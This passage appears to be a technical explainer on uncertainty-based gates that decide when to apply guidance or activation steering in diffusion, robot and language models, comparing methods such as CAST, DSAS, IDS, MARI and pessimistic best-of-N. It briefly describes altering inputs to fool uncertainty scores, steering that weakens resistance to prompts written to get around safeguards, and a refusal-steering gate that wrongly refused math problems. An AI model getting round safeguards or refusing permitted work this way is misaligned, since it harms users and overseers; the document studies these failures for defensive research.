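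Reconstruction error is another measure of distance. DOSER's main detector adds noise to an action, removes the noise in a single step with a diffusion model trained on the recorded actions, and measures how far the result is from the original. This is similar to PGDM's distance from the closest mix of archetypes, but a diffusion model can represent several separate clusters with gaps between them. On an artificial dataset with four clusters and known probabilities, the error had a correlation of 0.97 with the negative log-likelihood. As with Mahalanobis distance, a gate would need a version of the detector trained on the guide's data.

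### Predicted variance

For UA-Flow, which predicts a variance along with each velocity, Lao Beyer and Karaman train the standard deviation σ with a loss based on

e² / (2σ²) + log σ

where e is the error in the predicted velocity. The first term penalizes a small σ when the error is large, and the second penalizes a large σ. With an error of 2, the loss is 2.0 for σ = 1, about 1.2 for σ = 2 and about 1.5 for σ = 4, so the best choice of σ is the size of the error.

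Ordinary training would make this variance partly aleatoric. Many clean images can lead to the same intermediate sample, and each implies a different velocity, so the training targets vary even if the network predicts their average perfectly. UA-Flow estimates this spread and subtracts it, leaving a variance that is meant to reflect the network's error. Like any learned variance, though, it may not be high for inputs far from the training data.

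Lao Beyer and Karaman tested whether the uncertainty score rises with distance from the data. They generated 5,000 images without guidance, divided them into patches, and measured the distance in feature space from each patch to the third-nearest patch from real images. They computed the rank correlation between this distance and each of three scores. The correlation is 1 if the score and the distance put the patches in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed.

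| Images | UA-Flow | BayesDiff | Aleatoric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.51 | −0.57 |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | 0.46 | 0.13 | −0.32 |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels | 0.54 | 0.18 | −0.47 |

BayesDiff, an earlier method, estimates uncertainty about the parameters in the network's last layer. De Vita and Belagiannis compute the aleatoric score by estimating the finished image, adding fresh noise to it several times, and taking the variance of the resulting noise predictions.

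If the scores and distances are related as in a bivariate normal distribution, a correlation of 0.54 means that the patch with the higher score is farther from the data in about 69% of pairs. The figure is 56% for BayesDiff's correlation of 0.18 and 34% for the aleatoric score's −0.47. A gate using the aleatoric score would therefore tend to close on the most familiar patches and open on the least familiar.

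De Vita and Belagiannis designed their score to measure uncertainty in the data, so it needn't rise with distance from that data. They also developed it for diffusion models, and Lao Beyer and Karaman adapted it to flow matching. With its sign reversed, the score would have beaten BayesDiff on all three sets of images. But a gate could rely on the reversed score only if the original score also fell with distance for other models and data, so developers need to check whether a score rises or falls with distance on their own system.

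Even the best of these scores would need more testing before use in a gate. It measures the generator's uncertainty, not a separate guide's, and the test used ordinary generated images instead of deliberately unfamiliar inputs. When Lao Beyer and Karaman discarded the images with the highest scores, the rest were more realistic on average but covered less of the variety in real images. The score is therefore also high for some images that are merely unusual, and a gate might remove useful guidance from them.

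UA-Flow adds fairly little computation. Generating a 256-pixel image and computing its uncertainty took 25% more computation than generating the image alone, while BayesDiff more than doubled the computation. Most of UA-Flow's extra computation goes to tracking how uncertainty builds up over the whole generation. A gate that needs only the variance at the current step could skip this tracking.

### Entropy and growing confidence

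The cheapest score for a classifier is the entropy of its output probabilities:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Entropy is highest when all the classes are equally likely and zero when one class has a probability of 1. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99–1 prediction has an entropy of 0.06. Entropy detects ambiguity between known classes, but it can't separate the blurred photograph of a husky or wolf from the fox when both get a 50–50 prediction. It also fails to flag the fox as unfamiliar if the classifier is 99% confident that the fox is a husky.

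Confidence can even grow with distance from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. ReLU networks are a common type whose outputs consist of linear pieces joined together. As an input is scaled up, it eventually enters and stays in one piece that extends to infinity. There, the gap between the scores of any two classes normally grows linearly, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

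Suppose that, far from the training data, the husky score rises by 0.3 per unit of distance and the wolf score by 0.2. At 10 units the scores are 1 apart, giving a 73% probability of a husky. At 50 units they are 5 apart and the probability is 99.3%. The entropy drops from 0.58 to 0.04, although the classifier has no training data at either distance.

A gate based on this entropy would open wider as the input became less familiar. The effect depends on the target class. If the target is a husky, the gradient of the log-probability is already close to zero at 50 units, so opening the gate does little. If the target is a wolf, the gradient is almost at full strength, so the open gate lets through strong guidance that no data supports.

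The theorem holds for almost every direction, but it assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so it doesn't apply directly to images, although image classifiers can still be confidently wrong. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards with a fixed temperature is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but it can't prevent the problem because the gap between the scores keeps growing as the input grows.

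Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which classify inputs by their distance to training examples, avoid this problem because their predictions approach equal probabilities far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to an ordinary network and proves that this class eventually dominates the original ones as inputs move away from the training data. This guarantee concerns inputs far from all the data, so it helps less with a fox that closely resembles a husky.

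### Likelihood

A generative model trained on the guide's data could score an input by its likelihood, the probability density p(x) that the model assigns to it. The gate would close when the density is low. This seems reasonable because total probability is limited, so raising the density of the training examples leaves less for other inputs.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that likelihood can fail badly at telling familiar from unfamiliar inputs. They trained Glow, a generative model, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Encoding new CIFAR-10 images took 3.46 bits per pixel value, but encoding the house numbers took only 2.39. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the model assigned a higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images. Each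 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, and each bit doubles the density.

Two other types of generative model gave the same result, as did several other pairs of datasets. But a model trained on house numbers doesn't give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house-number images. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the lower variance of the house-number images. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) similarly describes the effect as most common when the new data are simpler than the training data.

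Density can be misleading because the densest point of a distribution may be nothing like its samples. Suppose a model's distribution is a bell curve with a variance of 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample is about 55 units away, because small differences in so many dimensions add up. If the centre were a plain grey image, that image would have a higher density than any ordinary sample. Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness, since it is zero at the centre.

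In a reply to their own finding, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed checking whether the likelihood is typical of the training data. In its simplest form the score is

u = |log p(x) − average log p over the training data|

which also rises when the likelihood is suspiciously high. The test detected the unfamiliar data in several of the hard cases, but two very different kinds of image can still have the same likelihood.

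A gate should score the guide's inputs, because its output may look ordinary even when it is wrong. Seo and colleagues found that a world model can turn an unfamiliar action into a familiar-looking prediction. In their driving example, the model had no data on cars entering a forbidden area, so when it predicted such a move, the imagined car jumped back to a safe place. A filter that checked only the likelihood of the model's internal states had a balanced accuracy of 77%, while one that also considered the action reached 92%.

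### Inputs altered to look familiar

Someone can change an input to lower an unreliable guide's uncertainty score and so keep the guide switched on. They can use the same method as guidance itself, computing how the score responds to each part of the input and then making many small changes that lower it.

Hein and colleagues altered images of random noise to make a classifier as confident as possible, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier trained to be unsure about ordinary noise could still be highly confident about slightly altered noise. They got better results by searching for the worst alterations during training and teaching the classifier to be unsure about those as well. An uncertainty score that works on naturally unfamiliar inputs can therefore fail on inputs chosen to defeat it. An attacker may also want to raise the score to force the fallback.

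The generator can cause a milder version of this problem without an attacker. Lao Beyer and Karaman's second guidance method pushes samples towards lower predicted uncertainty. On 256-pixel ImageNet images with no other guidance, it improved FID from 23.1 to 18.8. But a low score is then weaker evidence that the sample is familiar, because the method favours low scores even when they are mistaken. A gate would need a different score to check the result.

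### Judging a gate by its decisions

Researchers often compare uncertainty scores by calibration error and AUROC, neither of which shows how a gate will behave. *Calibration error* is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If the model is right on 70% of the inputs to which it assigns 90% confidence, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

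A model that is 90% confident about every input and right 90% of the time has no calibration error, but a gate can't use that confidence to decide which inputs to reject. Conversely, halving every uncertainty score could ruin calibration, but the gate would make the same decisions if the developers also halved its threshold.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but it averages over all thresholds, while a gate uses one. DOSER's reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.96 for detecting actions with moderate added noise. At the chosen threshold, which flagged about 1% of ordinary actions, it detected only 58% of the noisy ones.

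In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) compared the decisions produced by seven uncertainty scores, including entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and a three-copy ensemble. Their networks recognize human activities from cameras and other sensors, and a gate determines whether a robot acts on the result or defers to a fallback policy. They set the thresholds so that the robot acted equally often with each score.

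On the EGO4D dataset, where the network was right 63.5% of the time, AUROC ranged from 0.647 to 0.673. Each of the other six scores led to the same decision as entropy on about 98% to 99% of inputs. The choice of threshold mattered much more than the choice of score. Acting only on the most confident 10% of predictions reduced the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, while replacing entropy with another simple score changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

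The best threshold depends on how much worse an error is than a deferral. If a deferral has a loss of 1 and an error has a loss of 2, always acting gives an average loss of 0.73 per input, and acting on only the top 10% gives 0.94. If an error has a loss of 5, always acting gives 1.83 and acting on only the top 10% gives 1.00. The better choice changes even though the score and its AUROC stay the same.

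The close agreement doesn't show that every score is adequate, because four of the seven were calculated from the same output probabilities, and Gaus and colleagues didn't test feature distance or likelihood. The scores also stopped ranking errors reliably when accuracy fell below a threshold, which ranged from 33% to 70% across the three datasets. A score based on a weak guide's own predictions may therefore be unreliable even on familiar inputs.

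The scores were even worse at detecting new activities. When Gaus and colleagues left a random fifth of the EGO4D activities out of training, entropy detected them with an AUROC of 0.35, which is below chance. The network's average confidence was 74% on the new activities and 66% on the known ones, probably because it matched new actions to similar ones it had learned. When they left out the rarest activities instead, the AUROC rose to 0.67. A score can be good at finding likely errors among known activities and still rate new activities as less uncertain than known ones.

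For a guidance gate, the relevant error is using the guide where it makes the output worse. Developers can measure this with the same paired runs that test whether a guide fades, by recording whether the guided or the unguided output is better. They can then compare two uncertainty scores by setting their thresholds so that each closes the gate equally often. If the gates agree on 98 of 100 inputs, only the other two inputs can account for any difference in quality, and the score that takes less compute is probably the better choice. The test set needs to include inputs that are unfamiliar to the guide, since two scores can agree on ordinary inputs and differ completely on unfamiliar ones.

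## How is the fallback used in language models?

Most gates in language models switch steering off because the output doesn't need it, not because the input is unfamiliar. In both cases, the fallback is the language model without the steering vector.

Suppose developers compute a vector from rude and polite English emails, and add it to make a model's replies more polite. A gate could check any of three things first:

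- Does the reply need steering? If it is already polite, there is nothing to correct.
- Will the steered activations stay plausible? Too strong a push produces activations unlike any the model normally has, and the text can collapse into nonsense.
- Is the vector valid for this input? Adding it should still make this particular reply more polite.

A steering vector derived from English emails might not make a rude reply in Welsh more polite. The reply does need steering, and moderate steering may keep its activations plausible, so only a validity check would trigger the fallback to the default model.

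*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a *probe* (a simple classifier that reads a model's activations) that detects questions the model can't answer, and a vector that makes the model reply "unknown". When taken from another model, the probe kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC of the model's own probe, but the vector had only 30% to 79% of the effect of the model's own vector. This experiment changed the model instead of the input, but it shows that a detector can work well where the vector works poorly.

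### Gates that check whether the output needs steering

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, uses one vector to decide when to steer and another to do the steering. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, compute a condition vector c from harmful and harmless prompts, and a behaviour vector v that makes the model refuse. The activations h then change as follows:

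h becomes h + f(s) · α · v

Here s is the cosine similarity between the activations h and their projection onto c. It is 1 if h lies along the line of c and close to 0 if h is nearly perpendicular to it. The gate f is 1 when s is on one side of a threshold and 0 when it is on the other. An automatic search picks the threshold, the layer, and the side that triggers steering.

On 450 harmful test prompts, CAST raised the refusal rate of one model, Hermes 2 Pro, from 19.3% to 83.3%. On 500 harmless prompts, the model's refusal rate rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Without the gate, the same behaviour vector made models refuse harmless prompts too.

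The harmless test prompts came from the same collection of instructions as the harmless training prompts, so they resembled the gate's training data. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that on mathematics problems, which did not resemble that data, accuracy with CAST fell to 0% on two sets of problems for every model tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the problems had similarities on the harmful side of the threshold, so the gate opened wrongly and CAST made the model refuse to solve them.

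The failure may be partly due to steering when similarity is below the threshold rather than above it. In Hermes 2 Pro, CAST steers whenever the similarity is below 0.048. The model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and with that many dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.01 to any fixed vector. Real activations aren't random directions, but those unrelated to the condition vector would probably fall below the threshold and trigger a refusal. The gate in the AlphaSteer experiment also steered below its threshold. If steering happened above the threshold instead, unrelated activations would not trigger it.

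Lee and colleagues also use this property to restrict a model to one subject. For example, a rule can make the model refuse everything that doesn't resemble a health question. Such rules also worked on four categories absent from the training data, including gambling and malware. They reverse the fallback to the default model, because an unfamiliar input switches steering on.

Dynamically scaled activation steering, or DSAS, replaces the switch with a continuous weight. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, compute this weight separately for each layer and each token, which is a word or part of a word:

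t becomes (1 − p) · t + p · T(t)

Here t is the token's activations and T(t) is their fully steered version. The weight p comes from a logistic classifier:

p = 1 / (1 + e^{−(θ·t + b)})

The classifier learns θ and b by separating examples of the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic text, from a control set of text that should not be steered. The control set can differ from the examples of wanted behaviour. For example, if the vector makes a model refuse, the wanted examples are refusals, but the control set should contain a wide range of ordinary requests.

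The classifier's confidence can grow with distance from the training data, as with other classifiers, so an unfamiliar token can get nearly full steering or almost none, depending on which side of the classifier's boundary it falls. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest skipping layers where the classifier has low accuracy. This helps when a layer doesn't encode the behaviour, but it doesn't detect unfamiliar inputs.

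Like other logistic gates, DSAS never sets the weight to exactly zero. *Dr. No* (2026) steers models that read both images and text, so that they admit when they can't answer. It lets developers choose the minimum weight. If they set it above zero, every input gets some steering, so the system never returns to the default model.

### Gating single dimensions

CAST and DSAS add the whole vector whenever they steer. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add a gate for each dimension of the activations:

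h_d becomes h_d + α · g · m_d · v_d

Here g is the CAST or DSAS gate, and m_d is 1 only if dimension d passes two tests. The first checks whether the dimension separates unwanted from wanted examples. With 700 examples of each, its AUROC must be below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. The second, called the posterior gate, uses two bell curves, one fitted to each group. The dimension passes if its current value is more likely under the curve for unwanted examples. Dimensions that fail either test keep their original values.

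The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations when two models completed prompts chosen to provoke toxicity.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Default model | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 |

For each method, Fereidouni and colleagues report the steering strength that gave the lowest toxicity within fixed limits on side effects. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, could rise by at most 5% on Wikipedia sentences. The probability of correct answers on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, could fall by at most 3%. Choosing the best strength from the reported results makes the figures somewhat optimistic, but it does so for every method.

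Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that DSAS reduces toxicity more than CAST does while preserving more of the model's performance. In this comparison, DSAS was slightly ahead on Gemma but behind on Qwen.

Fereidouni and colleagues also tested a *range gate*, which steers a dimension only if its value is within 2.5 standard deviations of the average for unwanted examples. Suppose that in one dimension the toxic examples average 2 and the non-toxic examples average 0, both with a standard deviation of 1.

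| Current value | Posterior gate | Range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closed | Open |
| 2 | Open | Open |
| 10 | Open | Closed |

At 0, the range gate steers a value that already looks non-toxic, which helps explain why the posterior gate did better in all eight comparisons across models, tasks and methods. At 10, there are no toxic or non-toxic examples nearby. The range gate closes, but the posterior gate opens because 10 is closer to the toxic average.

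If the bell curves have different widths, the wider one gives the higher probability far from the data, so the posterior gate's behaviour there depends on which group varied more. If the non-toxic examples had a standard deviation of 1.5, for example, the gate would close at 10. Using both gates together would avoid steering at 0 and at 10, but Fereidouni and colleagues didn't test that combination.

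### Steering in proportion to the predicted error

*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) presents mechanistic error reduction with abstention (MERA), which uses a probe to predict how likely the model is to be wrong. MERA steers the model only if the predicted error is above a calibrated threshold, and steers more strongly as the predicted error rises. When MERA abstains, the model still answers, but without steering.

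Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use this formula for their version of MERA:

α = max(0, (λ − v·h) / ‖v‖²)

The product v·h measures how far the activations already point in the wanted direction, and λ is the threshold. Suppose v has length 1 and λ is 1. A state with v·h = 2 gets no push, a state at 0 gets a push of 1, and a state at −10 gets a push of 11. Each steered state ends up at the threshold. The state farthest below the threshold gets the strongest push, although there may be no evidence that the vector works there.

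Hedström and colleagues report that MERA improved accuracy on simple multiple-choice tasks and did better than existing steering methods. These tests support its use for correcting likely errors, but a high predicted error doesn't mean the steering vector can correct it.

There is also evidence that such a gate can do more than weaken steering overall. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares gated and ungated steering towards "unknown", with the ungated strength set so that both did equal harm on a separate group of questions. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the share of "unknown" replies on questions the model had answered wrongly and with uncertainty.

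| Model | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 29 | 25 |
| Qwen | 25 | 12 |
| Gemma | 17 | 15 |

The gate helped all three models, though only slightly for two of them. All the questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions, so the results are more about whether steering was needed than whether the inputs were familiar.

### Keeping the steered activations plausible

Vogels and colleagues designed In-Distribution Steering (IDS) to avoid pushing a model's activations too far. It applies the strongest push that keeps the steered activations similar to those the model produces on prompts where it already shows the desired behaviour.

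They build it in four steps:

1. Record the activations at the last token of prompts with and without the wanted behaviour. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages.
2. Reduce the activations to a smaller number of dimensions that keep about 40% of their variance.
3. Measure the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the group varies in each direction, from each target example to the target average. The 95th percentile of these distances becomes the limit ε.
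4. Steer only at layers where the vector separates the two groups well enough, with an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, above 0.7.

While the model is writing, the weight at each layer and token is

the largest α for which distance(h + α · v) ≤ ε

The system measures the distance to the target average in the reduced dimensions. The condition gives a quadratic equation in α, so the system can compute the weight without a search.

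The limit applies to where the activations end up, not to where they started. On a line with a target average of 0, a limit of 2 and a steering vector of 1, the formula becomes α = 2 − h:

| State before steering | Push | State after steering |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 12 | 2 |
| −3 | 5 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −3 | 2 |

The state at −10 is the least like the target group, but IDS pushes it the hardest, more than twice as hard as the state at −3. A gate for unfamiliar inputs would push it the least. IDS also pushes the state at 0, which is already at the centre of the target group, so it doesn't check whether the output needs steering either.

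In more than one dimension, the steering line can miss the target region. Suppose the target average is (0, 0), the limit is 2 and the vector is (1, 0). A state at (−10, 5) can't get closer than 5 to the average, because steering changes only the first number. In this case, IDS uses the α that brings the state as close as possible. Here α is 10, which moves the state to (0, 5), still outside the region. Setting α to zero would be a simple fallback, but IDS doesn't use it.

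The reduced dimensions also leave out about 60% of the variance, so activations could be very unusual in the discarded directions and still have a small distance.

Vogels and colleagues compared IDS with MERA and with a fixed vector at two strengths. Their score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected. If steering did more harm than good, the score is instead the share of good answers that it spoiled, with a minus sign. They ranked the four methods for each of six models, and the table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best. The single-token tasks include multiple-choice questions and spam detection.

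| Method | Single-token answers, 7 datasets | Longer text, 3 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| IDS | 1.67 | 1.39 |
| MERA | 1.93 | 2.39 |
| Fixed vector, strength 1.5 | 2.52 | 3.00 |
| Fixed vector, strength 1 | 3.07 | 2.83 |

The average scores show how large the differences behind the ranks were. On single-token answers, IDS averaged 0.70 and MERA 0.69 on Gemma 2 2B, while IDS averaged 0.29 and MERA 0.34 on Llama 3.1 8B.

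The methods differed most clearly on longer text. When the researchers steered Gemma 2 2B on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, MERA scored 0.01 with a perplexity of 18.1, and some of its output was nonsense. IDS scored 0.92 with a perplexity of 7.9. The fixed vector at strength 1 did about as well, with a score of 0.93 and a perplexity of 6.9, so an adaptive weight wasn't necessary for good results on this task.

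The comparison may also be unfair to MERA. Vogels and colleagues chose its threshold on a dataset of spam text messages and used that threshold for every task. They replaced the direction that MERA learns from its probe with a difference of averages.

None of these experiments compares inputs close to the contrastive examples with inputs far from them, so they don't show whether the larger pushes on far states are harmful. They also used MMLU as one of the tasks to improve, not as a check for side effects of steering towards something else.

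### Learning where an intervention helps

*Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes MARI, a system that comes closer to checking validity because it sets its threshold using inputs where the researchers know whether steering helped. Its guide is a set of small networks called adapters, each of which computes a change to the activations. MARI uses the adapter that gives the most confident prediction.

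The gate works by trying a small push before the model starts to answer:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Run it again with a small test push at one layer. A separate network, used only for this test, computes the push.
3. At each layer from there on, measure the distance between the activations in the two runs. The median of these distances is the energy E.

The guidance weight is then

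α = α_full if E ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

At zero, the system uses the original language model with its parameters unchanged. High energy means that the test push has a large effect on the rest of the network, which Yu, Li and colleagues treat as a sign that the full intervention is suitable.

They choose the threshold τ on a calibration set of science questions and held-out examples from the alignment tasks. They label each example by whether the intervention worked on it, and usually aim to keep the gate closed on 90% of the examples where it didn't. The threshold should therefore be the 90th percentile of those examples' energies. The paper's appendix gives this rule, but its main text gives the 10th percentile, which would open the gate on about 90% of those examples.

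The table shows the effect of removing the gate. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. Both columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and method | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, default model | 28.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, no gate | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, with gate | 61.8 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, default model | 44.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, no gate | 82.1 | 76.2 |
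| Qwen 2.5 32B, with gate | 81.9 | 84.2 |

With the gate, Llama scored about 3 points lower on TruthfulQA than without it, but avoided a loss of more than 8 points on MMLU. Qwen avoided a similar loss with almost no drop on TruthfulQA.

Yu, Li and colleagues then kept the threshold fixed and tested the system on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems quite different from the calibration examples. Accuracy was 77.4% both for the default model and for the gated system with a target of closing the gate on 90% of unsuitable inputs. With a target of 50%, it was 74.5%. In the AlphaSteer experiments, which used a different intervention and different models, CAST's accuracy on the same kind of problem fell to zero.

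This is the best evidence from any of these steering methods that a gate can protect the default model on unfamiliar inputs. But the intervention wasn't meant to improve mathematics, so a gate could pass the test by staying closed on every problem. A harder test would use unfamiliar questions where truthfulness matters, such as questions about common misconceptions in another language, and check whether the gate opens only when the adapters help.

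The energy score isn't necessarily low on unfamiliar inputs. If an unusual prompt makes the network very sensitive to small changes, the score will be high and the gate will open. Yu, Li and colleagues don't claim that the threshold works on arbitrary out-of-distribution inputs.

### Adding a validity check

A more direct validity check would measure the distance from the original activations to both groups of contrastive examples. In the number-line example, suppose the unwanted examples are centred on −3 and the target group on 0. A state at −3 is at the centre of the unwanted group, so it would get IDS's weight of 5. A state at −10 is far from both groups, so its weight would be zero instead of 12. Developers already have the activations for this check because they use them to compute the steering vector.

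The check would sometimes close the gate unnecessarily. For example, Welsh emails may be far from the English examples even if the vector works in both languages. Running the model with and without steering on the same inputs from outside the contrastive data would show whether the distance predicts where steering stops working.

Those tests should include adversarial prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* reports that steering can pass ordinary tests of side effects and still leave a model more vulnerable to such prompts. A gate that applies steering to these prompts would leave the model with this weakness, even if it preserves the model's scores on ordinary questions.

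### Choosing among finished answers

A reward model can also guide a language model without changing its activations. In *best-of-N selection*, the language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The default model here is the language model writing a single answer.

Because this selection can favour answers that the reward model overrates, especially when N is large, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract an uncertainty penalty from each answer's reward:

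score = r − λ · u, where u = ‖P − T‖²

T is a list of activations from inside the reward model, and P is a small network's prediction of them. The researchers train this network on a language model's ordinary answers to GSM8K questions. It should predict the activations well for similar answers and badly for unusual ones, so they use its error as the uncertainty score.

The small network must not be too good at this task. A larger network roughly halved the prediction error, but the accuracy of the selected answers fell from 82.2% to 80.2%. Yu, Wu and Block suggest that it also learned to predict the activations for unfamiliar answers, which made those answers harder to detect.

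The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the system chose from 512 candidates. The small network was trained only on GSM8K questions. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard contains various difficult reasoning tasks.

| Questions | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
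| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The reward model still added a little useful information on GSM8K, but the system did better without the reward on the other two sets. A gate could have removed the reward's influence by lowering its weight on unfamiliar questions, but pessimistic selection keeps that weight fixed.

The penalty can't trigger a fallback because only the differences between candidates matter. Suppose λ is 1 and three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0.5 and uncertainty scores of 1.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their final scores are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, so the second answer wins. If the question is so unfamiliar that every uncertainty score rises by 10, the final scores become −9.5, −9.2 and −9.6. The second answer still wins, and the reward has as much influence as before.

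Using the penalty alone doesn't restore the default model either, because the system still picks the most typical of the 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, this probably worked better than a true fallback to the default model. The penalty alone reached 22.1% accuracy, while selecting by reward alone reached at most 17.3% with any number of candidates. That includes a single candidate, which is equivalent to using the default model, so the default model's accuracy was at most about 17%.

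Some of the improvement may come from formatting. The prompts specified a format for the final number, and Yu, Wu and Block show an example in which the reward model gave a higher score to a long, wrong answer that did not follow that format. The penalty favoured answers in the usual format, which helps on these tests but might help less where good answers vary more in form.

### Changing what the reward model receives

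*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called EntRGi to diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill in a few tokens at a time. While the text is still incomplete, EntRGi uses a reward model's gradient to change the probabilities of the tokens that could fill each blank.

The reward model turns every token into a list of numbers called an embedding, but a blank has no single token yet. The system could use the average embedding of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This gives a smooth gradient, but the average may not resemble any real token's embedding, so it may be unlike the inputs the reward model was trained on. Alternatively, the system could draw one token at random. This gives the reward model the kind of embedding it was trained on, but the gradient is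 less accurate because it ignores the other possible tokens.

EntRGi mixes the two:

input = (1 − w) · average embedding + w · sampled embedding

w = H / log K

H is the entropy of the token probabilities and K is the number of possible tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens, with embeddings of 0 and 1. If each has a probability of 50%, their average embedding is 0.5, which doesn't match either token. The weight w is 1, so the reward model receives the sampled token. If the token at 0 has a probability of 99%, the average is 0.01, which is very close to that token's embedding. The weight is only 0.08, so the reward model receives almost exactly the average.

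In EntRGi, a higher w doesn't weaken guidance, because a separate, fixed setting determines how strongly the gradient changes the token probabilities. When entropy is high, the reward model gets more familiar inputs but keeps its full influence. The entropy also comes from the default model, so it can be low when the reward model is unreliable. For example, a diffusion language model may be certain of the next word in an unusual kind of document that the reward model has never scored.

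EntRGi modestly improved results on prompts from the benchmark Reward-Bench-2. With moderately random sampling, an independent judge model gave it an average score of 4.25, compared with 4.22 both for using only averages and for using only sampled tokens. Three or four gradient steps per denoising step worked best overall. With more than four, the independent judge's scores fell sharply, which Tejaswi and colleagues interpret as over-optimization of the reward. Returning to the default model would require skipping the gradient steps entirely, and EntRGi has no rule for doing so when the reward model is uncertain.

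## What can be guaranteed about a gated model?

A gate that is always either fully open or fully closed can make the output better or worse only when it opens. The rest of the time, the system produces exactly what its default model would. Averaged over all inputs, this gives an identity:

gated loss − default loss = P(open) · (average extra loss when open)

The extra loss is the guided model's loss minus the default model's loss on the same input. It is negative where the guide helps.

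Suppose 10% of inputs are unfamiliar to the guide, using the guide on those inputs adds 0.5 to the loss, and the gate wrongly opens on 20% of them. These errors add 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the average loss over all inputs, but 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the average loss on the unfamiliar ones. A guarantee that the harm is small on average over all inputs therefore doesn't rule out much greater harm on unfamiliar inputs.

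The average loss also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose the guide lowers the loss by 0.1 on familiar inputs and the gate opens on 95% of them. If 10% of all inputs are unfamiliar, the gated system's average loss is about 0.076 lower than the default model's. If 60% are unfamiliar, the same guide and gate make it 0.022 higher.

If following the guide can never add more than B to the loss, the gated system's expected loss exceeds the default model's by at most P(open) · B, where P(open) is the probability that the gate opens. Developers can make this bound as small as they like by opening the gate less often, but they also lose more of the guide's benefits. The bound is relative to the default model, so it gives little protection where that model performs badly.

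The identity doesn't apply to gates that use intermediate weights. If the default model would steer a robot to the left of an obstacle and the guide would steer it to the right, a guidance weight of one half might steer it straight into the obstacle.

### A gate that tests for evidence

In *LRT-Diffusion*, Sun and Cheng (2026) use a statistical test as a gate for robot policies and prove a bound on how often the gate opens. Their network has two output branches, called heads, that both receive the robot's current state. The *background head* learns from all the recorded actions, and the *good head* learns from the best 20%, ranked by a critic's estimate of how much better each action is than usual for its state. The default model is the background head alone, and guidance moves each denoising step towards the good head's prediction.

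At each step, the heads predict means μ_u and μ_c (good) with the same variance σ². The system draws the next half-finished action a and adds the following amount to its evidence ℓ:

(‖a − μ_u‖² − ‖a − μ_c‖²) / 2σ²

This is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the draw is under the good head than under the background head. If the background mean is 0 and the good mean and σ are both 1, a draw of 0.9 adds 0.4 to the evidence and a draw of 0.1 subtracts 0.4.

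A logistic gate turns the total so far into a guidance weight β:

β = β_max / (1 + e^{−(ℓ − τ)/δ})

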